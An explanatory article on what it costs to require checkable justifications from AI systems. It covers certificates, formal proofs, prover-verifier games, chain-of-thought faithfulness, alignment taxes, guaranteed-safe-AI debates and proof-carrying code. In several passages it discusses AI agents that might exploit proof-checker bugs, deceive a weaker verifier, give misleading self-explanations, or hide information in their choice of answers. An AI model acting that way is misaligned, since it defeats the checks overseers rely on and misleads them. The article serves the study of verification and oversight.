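# The capability cost of requiring AI systems to produce checkable justifications

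## What a checkable justification is and how its cost is counted

A checkable justification is evidence that accompanies an output, such as an answer, a program or a plan, and lets a simpler, more trusted party test a stated claim about that output without having to trust its producer. Computer scientists have worked with such evidence for decades, often to let one machine safely run code from an untrusted source. It matters for AI because language models now produce more text and code than people can review line by line, and some of it contains errors that are hard to spot. A government, a customer or an AI developer could respond by refusing any output that lacks a justification. Some answers would then be delayed, some would be worse, and some would never be produced. How much useful work would be lost depends heavily on what counts as a justification.

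### The factors of RSA-896

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges, in which the task is to find the two large primes whose product is the given number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published its two 135-digit factors, found on 19 September with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second.

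This case illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *producer* is the untrusted party that makes the output and its justification, here Weis, Claude and the factoring software together. The *checker* accepts or rejects what the producer submits, and here it is a program that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with RSA-896. A *certificate* is a justification in machine-readable form, in this case the two factors. The *specification* is the exact statement that the certificate has to establish, which here is that the factors are two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-896. Without the words "greater than 1", the pair 1 and RSA-896 would qualify, and even a flawless checker would accept a worthless answer. The specification does not require the factors to be prime, so anyone who wants to know that they are prime needs further evidence.

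The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted justification to establish its claim. Here it contains the specification, the multiplication routine, the machine that runs it, and the checker's own copy of RSA-896. The 30 GPU-years of searching are outside it, because multiplying the factors would reveal a wrong answer even if the factoring software were full of bugs.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it accepts every true claim that comes with a proper justification. Suppose a checker multiplies only the last three digits of each proposed factor of RSA-896 and compares the last three digits of the result with those of RSA-896. The true factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391, so the checker accepts them. It is complete but unsound, because it would also accept the numbers 919 and 489 themselves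 as the factors. A checker that can't handle numbers above 100 digits may be sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects the true factors. Unsoundness misleads the user, while incompleteness is one way that requiring checkable justifications reduces capability, because correct answers are rejected.

Factoring is easier than most cases because the answer is its own certificate. Usually the producer has to add evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with graphs, which are points joined by lines. A graph is bipartite if one can colour every point red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, so the user has to trust it. A certifying program supplies the colouring with a yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of lines with a no. The loop proves that the graph isn't bipartite,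 because the colours would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of lines. The user can check this without knowing why every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop or how the program found one. If the checker rejects the evidence, the user discards the answer too, even though it may be right.

The same division of labour works for whole programs. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula had the producer attach a proof that the code obeys the recipient's published "safety policy", the usual name for a specification in that setting.

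### Three things a rule could demand

A rule for AI systems could require a formal proof checkable by a program, an argument that a weaker model or a person can check, or a readable record of the reasoning behind the output. These give quite different guarantees.

A formal proof is a derivation in a language so exact that software can check every step. Lean is the best-known such language at present. Its largest demonstration came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem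 it proves is exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the raw proof. Software could settle the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

A formal proof guarantees that a precise statement follows from stated axioms, but not that the statement is the intended one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states this limit and lists what a user must still trust under its strictest procedure, including that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox contains the untrusted code, that the checkers don't all share a bug, and that the statement is free of human error. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious code.

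There was a reason for that caution. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel (the small component that checks all proofs) and in other checkers, once AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He responded with `con-leche`, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

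An argument for a weaker checker gives up this kind of certainty in exchange for reach. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, carry soundness and completeness over to language models. A large model π, the prover, writes a solution π(x) to a problem x, and a smaller model v, the verifier, scores it between 0 and 1. In the ideal case:

- Completeness: for every x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
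- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every x, if π′(x) is incorrect then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

No neural network or person meets these conditions, so Kirchner and colleagues use relaxed versions. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions and rarely accept wrong ones from a prover with limited training in deceiving it. The result is an error rate against particular provers, and a stronger prover, or one trained differently, might deceive the same verifier. The method works on reasoning in ordinary language, but the experiments used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, which make it easy to tell right from wrong during training.

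A readable record is instead about what the model did to reach its output. The usual candidate is the *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. A reader might learn from it that the model guessed or cheated on a test, even when the output looks fine. But a reader can't assume the text has *faithfulness*, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that reasoning text can be a valid derivation of the answer without being the computation the model performed, and that it can omit factors that drove the result. The record therefore guarantees something about what the model did only to the extent that it is faithful, which a reader can't determine from the text alone.

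Correctness and faithfulness can each occur without the other. The factors of RSA-896 are correct however they were found. A completely accurate log of a failed search would record the whole process without establishing anything about the number.

An explanation is not a checkable justification just because a reader finds it plausible. A chatbot asked why it gave an answer will produce a fluent paragraph, which may have little to do with the cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates persuasiveness from faithfulness for this reason, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that gives a coherent rationale for a choice may be generating a reason without having identified the source of the decision. A persuasive explanation also does not show that the answer is right. *From Plausible to Actionable*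 (2026) cites studies in which people often found models' explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong.

Explanations do carry information about how a model will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanations of its own choices helped five other models predict its behaviour. But about 7% of frontier models' explanations, and about 15% of those from two small models, were so misleading that every predictor got the behaviour wrong. In one such case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a dilemma about whom a car should hit. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to all five predictions. There is no step at which someone can catch the misleading explanations, and a model with a reason to mislead would presumably do worse than average.

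### Where the cost appears

Requiring checkable justifications may also make code run slower, because code that has to stay simple enough to justify can't use every optimization.

The certificate itself also takes up space and takes time to check. Both are trivial for RSA-896. Even a long certificate can be quick to check. The Riemann proof fills 175,187 Lean modules, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes.

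Producing the certificate is often the harder part. Before `con-leche`, Breitner tried to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. The checker kept having to work out extra facts that it needed to prove its verdict but presumably not to reach a correct one. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax", and he dropped the design partly because the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

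A model trained to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify may also solve fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. It may be partly an artefact of the training method, since *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports better checkability with no loss of accuracy when a separate model rewrites finished solutions.

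The remaining measure is *coverage*, the share of useful work for which a producer can make an acceptable justification at all. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, enough for the problems in an introductory course, but also of many problems with no known certificate. In theory, coverage is better, because they prove that every deterministic program has a version that certifies its results, in a weak sense, and is slower by at most a constant factor. But the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, so the effort shifts to proving correctness. These results also concern problems with exact specifications, and nobody has such a specification for a sound legal strategy or a well-judged letter of condolence.

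AI safety researchers already have terms for such costs. In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defined an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system (roughly, getting it to do what people intend). *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into performance taxes (the model does worse than an unaligned baseline), development taxes (researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (delay). AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

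Leike's most useful move is to turn lost performance into computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing per answer to get back to the baseline's performance, the tax is T%. Having to generate two answers every time and keep the better one is a 100% tax. (Leike puts the tax for four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40%. By the convention of the two-answer case it is 30%, because one of the four would have happened anyway.)

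The acceptable tax depends on the setting. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch to a rival. A much higher tax is tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. The tax can also be negative, as it was for OpenAI's early instruction-following models, which customers mostly preferred to raw models of similar size.

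Most of the accounts above fit this scheme. Slower results, longer checks, extra effort per answer and lost accuracy can all be expressed, at least roughly, as extra computing. Writing specifications and building checkers are development taxes that also delay deployment. Coverage fits badly because where no acceptable justification exists, no amount of extra computing gets the model back to the baseline, so Leike's T has no finite value.

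### A simple accounting

Because coverage behaves so differently, it helps to keep it separate. The formula below is home-made, taken from none of the works named above, and the numbers in it are purely illustrative. Let c be coverage, with each piece of work weighted by its value. Let p be the fraction of its value that the covered work keeps once it has to carry a justification, after all the other accounts have taken their share. Let f be the fraction of its value that the rest of the work keeps under the rule. Then

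value retained = c·p + (1 − c)·f

If c = 0.6 and p = 0.98, a producer can justify 60% of the work and loses 2% of its value in doing so.

| Treatment of unjustified work | f | Value retained | Share of retained value that is unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0.588 | 0% |
| Half of its value gets through | 0.5 | 0.788 | 25% |
| Full exemption | 1 | 0.988 | 40% |

The ban loses 0.412, of which 0.4 comes from missing coverage. Eliminating the capability loss from producing justifications (p = 1) would recover only 0.012, whereas raising coverage from 0.6 to 0.7 would recover 0.098. Under a full exemption, the rule loses almost no capability, but 40% of the work goes unchecked. The exemption also turns the producer's incentive to extend coverage into a small disincentive, because each further tenth of the work brought under the checker now loses 0.002.

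Between these extremes, raising f lowers the cost but increases leakage. Each increase of 0.1 in f restores 0.04 of value, all of it from work that the checker doesn't cover. The people who write the rule don't fully control f. A ban sets it to zero on paper, but the real figure is higher if users quietly route work through an *unverified channel*, meaning any path that avoids the checker. Some of the work counted in f may be harmless, for instance when a slower human expert does it instead and takes responsibility for it. In that case, the last column of the table overstates the leakage.

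The value of c depends on which kind of justification the rule accepts. If only formal proofs count, c is probably small outside mathematics and some software, but it could be close to 1 if a readable record is enough, since a reasoning model can attach its chain of thought to almost anything. A regulator could therefore raise coverage by accepting weaker evidence, and the table would show less unchecked work even though nobody had checked the work more closely.

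## Three views of what a requirement would cost

Few people now dispute that a computer can check a finished formal proof with little computation. They disagree about the other effects of requiring one. On the *feasibility view*, AI will write the proofs, performance will barely suffer, and governments should demand proofs from dangerous systems. On the *coverage view*, a requirement would mainly rule out useful work for which nobody can write an adequate specification, or an adequate model of the world to go with it. On the *leakage view*, people who find a requirement burdensome will get it waived, meet it in form only, or move the work where it can't be checked.

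### The affordability view

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, makes the boldest proposal. They want powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), to run only with a machine-checkable proof that it meets requirements set by humans.

Their argument starts from the fact that proofs are harder to find than to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a valid one is hard. Checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. They give the example of a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, written in 300 lines of Python.

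With a sound checker, people don't need to trust the AI that writes the code and the proof, even if it is hostile and highly intelligent, as long as it doesn't write the checker. But the checker only ensures that the output meets the specification, so a hostile AI could still choose the most harmful output that does.

Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI find the proofs. They treat proving as a search problem, like Go and chess, which machines already play better than people. Splitting a proof in two makes the search far smaller, because two searches for proofs of length n cover 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while one search at full length covers 2²ⁿ. With n = 20, that is about 2 million candidates instead of 1.1 trillion, provided the system can guess the right halfway point. In 2023 the best result they could cite was a Meta program that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and they expected the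 remaining capabilities soon. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports that expectation, at least for mathematics.

Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim about capability is that replacing neural networks with proved software shouldn't reduce performance. They argue that a network's advantage lies in learning, and that once it has discovered a good algorithm, ordinary code can run that algorithm at least as fast and is much easier to prove things about. But someone first has to extract the algorithm from the network. An AI might write down what it has learned, but they concede that this may take AGI-level intelligence, which could be too late. A second AI could instead extract the algorithm from the first one's network using *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what trained networks compute internally.

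In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated process that turned a network that had learned to add into Python code. A verification tool then proved that the code correctly adds any numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it provides little evidence about how much capability a language model would lose in such a conversion, because addition has a short, exact specification, unlike most of what people use language models for. He still concludes from it that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are.

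"Affordable" here partly means "worth it". Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the infrastructure might be very expensive, but they compare its cost with a world economy of about $105 trillion a year and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more cautious proposal. It combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The certificate can be a full proof, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing increases. Developers would have to meet this requirement only above some threshold of risk or capability. One of the precedents is bridge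 building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

They argue that developers could spread the cost over many systems. Developers have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with every new model, but they might be able to reuse a specification and a verification method. If these cost F to build and each verification costs m, then the cost per system across n systems is F/n + m, which falls towards m as n grows. The saving depends on the same specification still suiting the later systems.

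More recent writers argue that AI has already reduced the work of producing proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, starts from seL4, a small operating-system core whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years to prove correct, or half a person-day per line. At that rate, bugs cost most developers less than proofs would. Kleppmann argues that AI suits the job because the checker rejects any invalid proof the model makes up, and the model can try again. He expects writing the specification to become the hard part, but thinks it is still far quicker than proving the code by hand.

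The size of the saving is hard to pin down. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that formalizing a 166-page OpenAI paper by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, while OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. The estimate assumes 800 hours per page, and the 17 hours presumably measures elapsed time and leaves out the computing bill. Joining proofs also takes work. Galois, a company that specializes in formal verification, criticizes isolated proofs and bespoke pipelines in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* and calls for guarantees that survive translation between provers, compilers and hardware.

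Some of these writers propose rules. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, would bar an AI agent from taking any action until automatic solvers had proved it safe against formalized business rules. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls for combining AI's creativity with formal specification and proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, would have the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. Miranda suspects that people may be unable to outsource checking the question, and the coverage view starts from that task.

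### The coverage view

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, is the classic attack on program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues hear the proof at a blackboard, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalize it and use it, which gives them many chances to find errors. Even so, Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years. They argued that a program verification gets none of this scrutiny because it is too long, shallow and dull for anyone to read, and concluded that it couldn't raise anybody's confidence in a program.

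Later developments have weakened that part of the paper. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and they didn't foresee people accepting the Riemann proof unread. But experts still had to vet its formal statement, so some of the social process survives in checking the specification. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan had already argued in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) that verification can support the social process. Lipton himself acknowledged in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that verification had become widely used for hardware designs.

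Their argument about specifications has held up much better. A requirement begins as an informal wish, and no proof can cover the step from that wish to a formal statement. The formal statement for a textbook algorithm is short and stays the same for decades, but for a working system it may be about as long as the system itself and may change daily. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues also cite an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up over half of any production program, and they regard such code as unverifiable by definition. If they are right, the F in the sum above is never finished. AI can redo the proof after each change, but a person still has to decide whether the new specification describes what people want.

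Tegmark and Omohundro reply, in effect, that there is no alternative. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, a violation must exist, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit how long a proof can be. De Millo and colleagues cite Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula of up to a thousand bits in one simple class would fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. That is a worst case, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove things about, but doing so limits what they can build.

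In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) located the difficulty instead in the difference between an algorithm and a program running on a machine. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove that it sorts any list. A running program causes physical events, so whether it sorts the list also depends on the chips and the power supply. Fetzer concluded that completely reliable verification of what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility". This result is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out certainty but leaves open how much risk a proof removes.

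The software a program runs on can cause the same kind of trouble as hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that running a verified version of the compression library zlib on many test inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which executes Lean programs and was part of the trusted base.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applied both lines of criticism to the AI proposals. He grants that AI will help with proving, but argues that the bottleneck comes earlier, in modelling the world and measuring its starting state. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with software that engineers had checked for bugs using formal methods. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even a perfect guarantee against bugs would leave the other 80%.

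Biological effects are even harder to predict. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, or that a remote chatbot is the one its certificate describes.

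The replies concede some points and defend others. Martinez Suñe points out that guaranteed safe AI promises a quantified failure rate, not a rate of zero. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) that the model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. To assess a virus, she would check every protein it encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve it only if no pair could let it into a cell. She would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie the proof to the right machine.

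This is a good answer to the charge of impossibility, but it sacrifices some capability. Ammann keeps soundness by giving up completeness, and she notes that the virus test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Omohundro makes a similar trade in a comment on her reply. He says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the proof would only need to show that the synthesizer makes nothing else, which is far easier. The synthesizer then couldn't make useful sequences that the board hasn't yet approved.

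A further safeguard could reduce capability more than either. A hostile AI might hide harmful information in its choice among several correct answers. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the answer is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. A looser version would limit how much information the choice can convey. Factoring meets the strict requirement, but hardly any design, plan or piece of writing does.

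Ammann also concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, since natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains, research processes and the security of critical software, and thinks that many narrow applications could add up to wide reach. One commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work has formally checkable solutions, and the coverage view depends on that fraction. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, criticized advocates for discussing closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important.

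### The leakage view

The leakage view combines points from several authors, most of whom were arguing for something else. Some of them belong to the affordability camp.

Kleppmann argues that proofs have cost developers more than bugs have, and that users bear much of the cost of the bugs. A developer may therefore want an exemption even where society would gain from the proof. Funders began paying for verification projects in the late 1960s, and more than twenty years later Maarten van Emden judged that those projects had not affected how people build software. De Millo and colleagues describe an algorithm, Reverse Cuthill-McKee, that beat its predecessor in practice for years before anyone could prove it was better. They write that any program containing it was unverifiable, and that programmers "perversely went on using it". One of the letters replying to their paper, in *Comments on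 Social Processes and Proofs*, came from a business manager who took the paper as an explanation of why not to seek proofs at all.

None of these people were required to prove their software correct, so their behaviour shows only that they preferred working software to proved software, given the effort each took at the time. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to be tempted the same way under a requirement. They write that any costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, and they offer reusable specifications partly as a remedy.

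A requirement can also fail through compliance in form, where the certificate exists and is valid. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the word "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the code matches its specification, but not whether it is safe or what happens outside its limits. The stamp can do harm if people remove safeguards because of it. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs shouldn't have any.

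A specification also loses its value when developers adjust it to fit the program. De Millo and colleagues observed that this happens in ordinary development, without bad faith, each time a program fails and the team revises both the program and the specification. AI makes this easier, since the same system can now write the program, the specification and the proof. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study existing code, write specifications for it and prove theorems, over 1,200 so far, with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so at least some of their specifications did more than restate the code. But a developer who only wanted to call a program verified could presumably ask for specifications that just restate it.

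The remaining view is that a requirement would move capability elsewhere. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but says it would be uncompetitive to do this instead of building generally capable AI. Omohundro answers that an AI which accepts only formal problem statements, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved just as well. This holds only for problems that somebody can state formally, so the dispute about competition also depends on how many problems the approach covers.

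Tegmark and Omohundro agree with the leakage view about the problem of evasion, but they believe it can be solved. They recall that when Meta gave academics access to a language model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked within a week, and they say that ordinary political or corporate processes can't stop people from running such models. They therefore want hardware that blocks unproved code.

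### Four questions that divide them

The views differ on how large the direct overhead would be, what share of work justifications can cover, whether the effort per proof will fall faster than output grows, and how widely the rules would apply.

| Question | Affordability view | Coverage view | Leakage view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the direct overhead? | Near zero when the software runs, moderate and falling when someone produces the proof | Tolerable wherever an exact specification exists | High enough, for whoever pays it, to be worth avoiding |
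| How much useful work can be covered? | Most dangerous uses, beginning with software and infrastructure | Little that depends on people, language or biology | A large share on paper, under weak specifications |
| Does AI lower the cost of justification faster than it adds work needing it? | Yes, because proof was the expensive part | For proofs, yes; for specifications and world models, no | It makes unchecked work cheaper too, so the temptation remains |
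| Do rules bind where the capability is? | Yes, once hardware enforces them | Mainly in closed, well-understood domains | Seldom; waivers and unchecked systems take up the work |

The overhead is the easiest to measure, but a low figure would settle less than it seems to. It would refute the leakage view only if the people who bear the overhead also found it low. In the earlier accounting, the overhead determines p, the value that covered work keeps, but not coverage.

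A single percentage for coverage would also be misleading without the specification. "This program never reads outside its own memory" and "this program does what the customer wanted" both count as covered if proved, but the first is much easier to state. Ammann's list of suitable domains and Dickson's list of hopeless ones overlap less than the tone of their exchange suggests. They disagree most about DNA synthesis, where suitability depends on whether the specification is a list of approved sequences or a definition of harm.

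Kleppmann and Dickson can accept the same facts about whether proofs will keep pace with output and still reach different conclusions, because the result depends on how much of the work is specification and how many more programs people produce. Suppose, purely for illustration, that proof is 90% of the work of justifying a program and specification is 10%. If AI eliminates the work of proof, the work per program falls to a tenth, all of it specification. If AI also leads people to produce twenty times as many programs, each with its own specification, the total work doubles. If specification were only 1% of the work, the total would instead fall to a fifth. Reusable specifications reduce the total in both cases, while specifications that people have to keep revising increase it.

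Whether rules can be enforced depends on who can run dangerous AI. If it needs an enormous data centre, a regulator has only a few large sites to inspect. In his comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro said this would be the simpler problem, but that recent results with small models suggested even a model on a phone might be able to do harm. In that case, phones would also need hardware that refuses to run unproved code.

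## Proof-carrying code and typed assembly language

Researchers have measured the direct overhead of requiring proofs since 1996, when George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University introduced proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system's kernel, its core program, to run machine code from untrusted sources at full speed. A kernel can protect itself by checking such code as it runs, but the checks slow the code down. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the kernel do the checking before the code first runs.

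### From safety policy to execution

The scheme has five steps. The consumer is the party that will run the code.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the code may assume when it starts), a set of proof rules, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. A proof of the formula guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
2. The producer compiles the program and applies the procedure to the machine code, which yields the formula to prove.
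3. The producer proves the formula, usually with an automatic theorem prover, and ships the proof with the code.
4. The consumer applies the same procedure to the code it received and checks that the enclosed proof establishes the resulting formula.
5. If the proof passes, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further tests.

The consumer derives the formula from the code it receives, so an attacker can't pair a dangerous program with a proof about a harmless one. Changing the code usually changes the formula, and the old proof doesn't prove the new formula. If an altered program still passes the check, it still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee concede that a digital signature would probably be quicker to check, but it only identifies who produced the code, and a trusted person can sign an unsafe program.

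The proof checker is about five pages of C. Finding a proof is harder, because no program can decide in every case whether one exists. Necula considers it an engineering advantage that the producer searches for the proof once, in advance, since the search may be slow or need human help. A producer who cannot complete the proof can also add a run-time test where the difficulty arises, which makes the missing fact easy to prove but slows the program somewhat.

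### A loop that adds up an array

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, work through a function that adds up an array of integers. In simplified form, with readable names in place of the machine's registers, the compiled code is:

```
     s = 0
     i = 0
L1:  if i ≥ n, go to L2
     s = s + memory[a + 4i]
     i = i + 1
     go to L1
L2:  return s
```

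Here a is the address of the array, n is its length, and each integer takes up four bytes. The dangerous step is the memory read, which would fall outside the array if i were negative or at least n. In the source language, every array access includes a test that prevents this. The compiler removed the test because it determined that the test could never fail, but the consumer has no reason to trust that conclusion.

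The checker can't follow the loop round by round, since n could be any length. The compiler therefore supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds whenever execution reaches L1. In this case the invariant is that s is an integer and i ≥ 0. The precondition is that a points to an array of n integers, with n at least 1. Given both, the procedure produces a formula with these parts:

- At the start, 0 is an integer and 0 ≥ 0, so the invariant holds on arrival.
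- If the invariant holds and i ≥ n, then s is an integer, so the result has the promised type.
- If the invariant holds and i < n, then a + 4i is a safe address to read, s + memory[a + 4i] is an integer, and i + 1 ≥ 0, so the invariant holds again on the next round.

Only the claim that the address is safe takes any work to prove. The policy includes a rule that a + 4i is safe to read if a is an integer array of length n, 0 ≤ i and i < n. The precondition establishes that a is such an array, the invariant establishes 0 ≤ i, and the loop test establishes i < n. The consumer doesn't have to trust the invariant, because the formula requires a proof that it holds at the start and after each iteration. If the compiler left 0 ≤ i out of the invariant, the invariant would still be true but too weak, and the proof would fail even though the code is safe.

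The proof covers memory safety and types, not whether the function returns the sum. If someone changed the plus sign in the fourth line to a minus, s would still be an integer, every address would still be safe, and the checker would accept the program. The compiler can work out the specification from the type declarations in the source program, so nobody has to write anything extra. This is a large part of why the overheads below are so much lower than the half person-day per line that engineers spent proving seL4 correct.

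### The packet filters

Necula and Lee's 1996 experiment used packet filters, small routines that check each packet arriving from the network and select the ones an application should receive. A filter runs inside the kernel, often thousands of times a second. The policy allowed it to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone, and it could jump only forwards, so that it was guaranteed to finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a workstation processor of the time.

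| Filter | What it accepts | Instructions | Total size with proof (bytes) | Validation (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All packets of the internet protocol, IP | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | Packets for one port of the transport protocol TCP | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

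The proofs were about three times the size of the code. Once validated, the certified filters ran faster than all three alternatives in a test on 200,000 packets from a busy university network. Filters for the BSD Packet Filter, the standard method, took about ten times as long.

Validation happens only once, so a certified filter recovers the validation time after N = V/d packets, where V is the validation time and d is the time the filter saves on each packet. For Filter 4, V is 1,710 microseconds. Necula and Lee report N for each alternative, and dividing V by N gives d.

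| Rival | How it protects the kernel | Packets to break even | Saving per packet (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSD Packet Filter | An interpreter carries out the filter's instructions one at a time and tests each memory access | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| Modula-3 | A trusted compiler accepts only a type-safe language and adds tests where it needs them | 10,500 | 0.16 |
| Software fault isolation | A tool inserts extra instructions that keep memory accesses inside a permitted region | 28,000 | 0.06 |

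The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the slowest of these break-even points came within half a minute. They don't include the producer's work. The theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it ran unaided, and sometimes a person had to add a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. At a saving of 0.06 microseconds per packet, recovering 5 seconds of proving would take about 80 million packets, or nearly a day on that network. But the producer has to prove each filter only once, however many machines run it.

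The comparison with software fault isolation is the fairest, because Necula and Lee inserted the extra instructions into the same hand-written code. The certified filters ran about 25% faster than the isolated ones, even though the isolated ones followed a looser rule that let them read the whole 2,048-byte block around a packet. The other two comparisons also reflect differences that have little to do with proof. A compiler produced the Modula-3 filters, while Necula and Lee tuned the certified ones by hand. The BSD filters were slow mainly because they ran in an interpreter, which a compiler could replace, as one later did in Linux's eBPF.

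The four filters also contain no loops, which are the hardest part of the problem. Necula and Lee did certify one routine with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum that ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version and took 3.6 milliseconds to validate. But they had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they saw the need for invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

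### Touchstone and the cost of automatic proofs

A compiler is well placed to supply invariants because it already analyses loops to speed them up. Touchstone, a certifying compiler that Necula and Lee presented in 1998, translates a type-safe subset of C into optimized code annotated with types and loop invariants. A theorem prover then automatically proves each function safe.

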